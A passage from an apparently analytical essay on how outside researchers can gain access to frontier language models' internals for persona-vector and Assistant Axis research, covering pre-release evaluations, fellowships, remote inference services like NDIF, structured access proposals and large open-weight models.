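Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't evaluate it themselves. This is a serious limitation because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report, and suggests that Congress should ask to see the full version.

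Under similar terms, an outside team might be able to report that Claude has an Assistant Axis but not publish the role scores behind that conclusion. This would still be far better than no outside measurement. Anthropic would also have less reason to redact the details, since a map of a model's characters is much less useful to a competitor than data on its training runs.

### Current routes to the inside

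Government institutes and independent evaluators already test some frontier models before release, but they usually have little time and cannot see the activations. The UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days for most evaluations. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1's answers and visible reasoning. Its evaluation relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit the published summary. This kind of access is enough for a behavioral study like ContextEcho but not for extracting a persona vector, and it appears to have produced no persona vectors from a closed model.

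Fellowships have been more productive. They let outside researchers work with people who study Claude's internals every day, and they led to the Assistant Axis. But the Assistant Axis paper by Lu and colleagues reports no activations from Claude, so fellowships have improved the methods without providing evidence about a closed model's internals.

Remote services let researchers study large models without buying the hardware to run them. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) presents a system in which a researcher writes an experiment as a set of operations, and a server runs them between the steps of a large model's computation. The US National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) and its European counterpart, eDIF, give researchers free access to the internals of widely used open models, according to Michaelov and colleagues. Such services suit persona research well, because it needs only averages to extract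 a vector and an addition at a chosen layer to steer. But they can't help with models whose developers keep the weights private, and they don't appear to have led to a published Assistant Axis for any of the largest open models.

*Structured access* (2022) suggests that a researcher could study a closed model by sending its developer an automated analysis tool, which the developer would run on the model before returning the results. Approved researchers could also get deeper access if they agreed not to share anything that would help others reproduce the model. A simple tool for persona research could contain the role prompts and questions that Lu and colleagues have published, and return only the table of similarities.

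The researcher would have to trust the developer to run the tool properly. Charnock and colleagues discuss secure enclaves, protected computing environments that could allow deeper access without exposing sensitive information, but these still require everyone involved to be online at the same time. Privacy-preserving tools also need to become more efficient for very large computations. No developer appears to have tried such an exchange for persona research.

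### What the largest open models can add

Outsiders can study Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 and the largest Qwen models without permission. These models use a mixture-of-experts design, which the Assistant Axis study didn't include, and some also have extensive reasoning training. Finding the axis in several of them would largely answer the objection that it might exist only in smaller, dense models. It would provide much less evidence about the effects of Anthropic's or OpenAI's post-training, which other companies' models don't share.

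OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models are useful because they come from a frontier developer. Zeng and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's post-training may have more strongly encouraged some dispositions and discouraged others, which could explain why fewer general traits responded to steering in gpt-oss-20b than in Qwen3-8B. If OpenAI trains its closed models similarly, some persona vectors that work well in Qwen will probably have little effect in those models.

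The larger gpt-oss-120b would be a better test, and anyone can download it. But researchers could not tell from open weights alone which stage of training had made a trait hard to steer. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could trace such changes in OLMo-3 because its developers also released checkpoints from throughout training, but OLMo-3 7B is far smaller than a frontier model.
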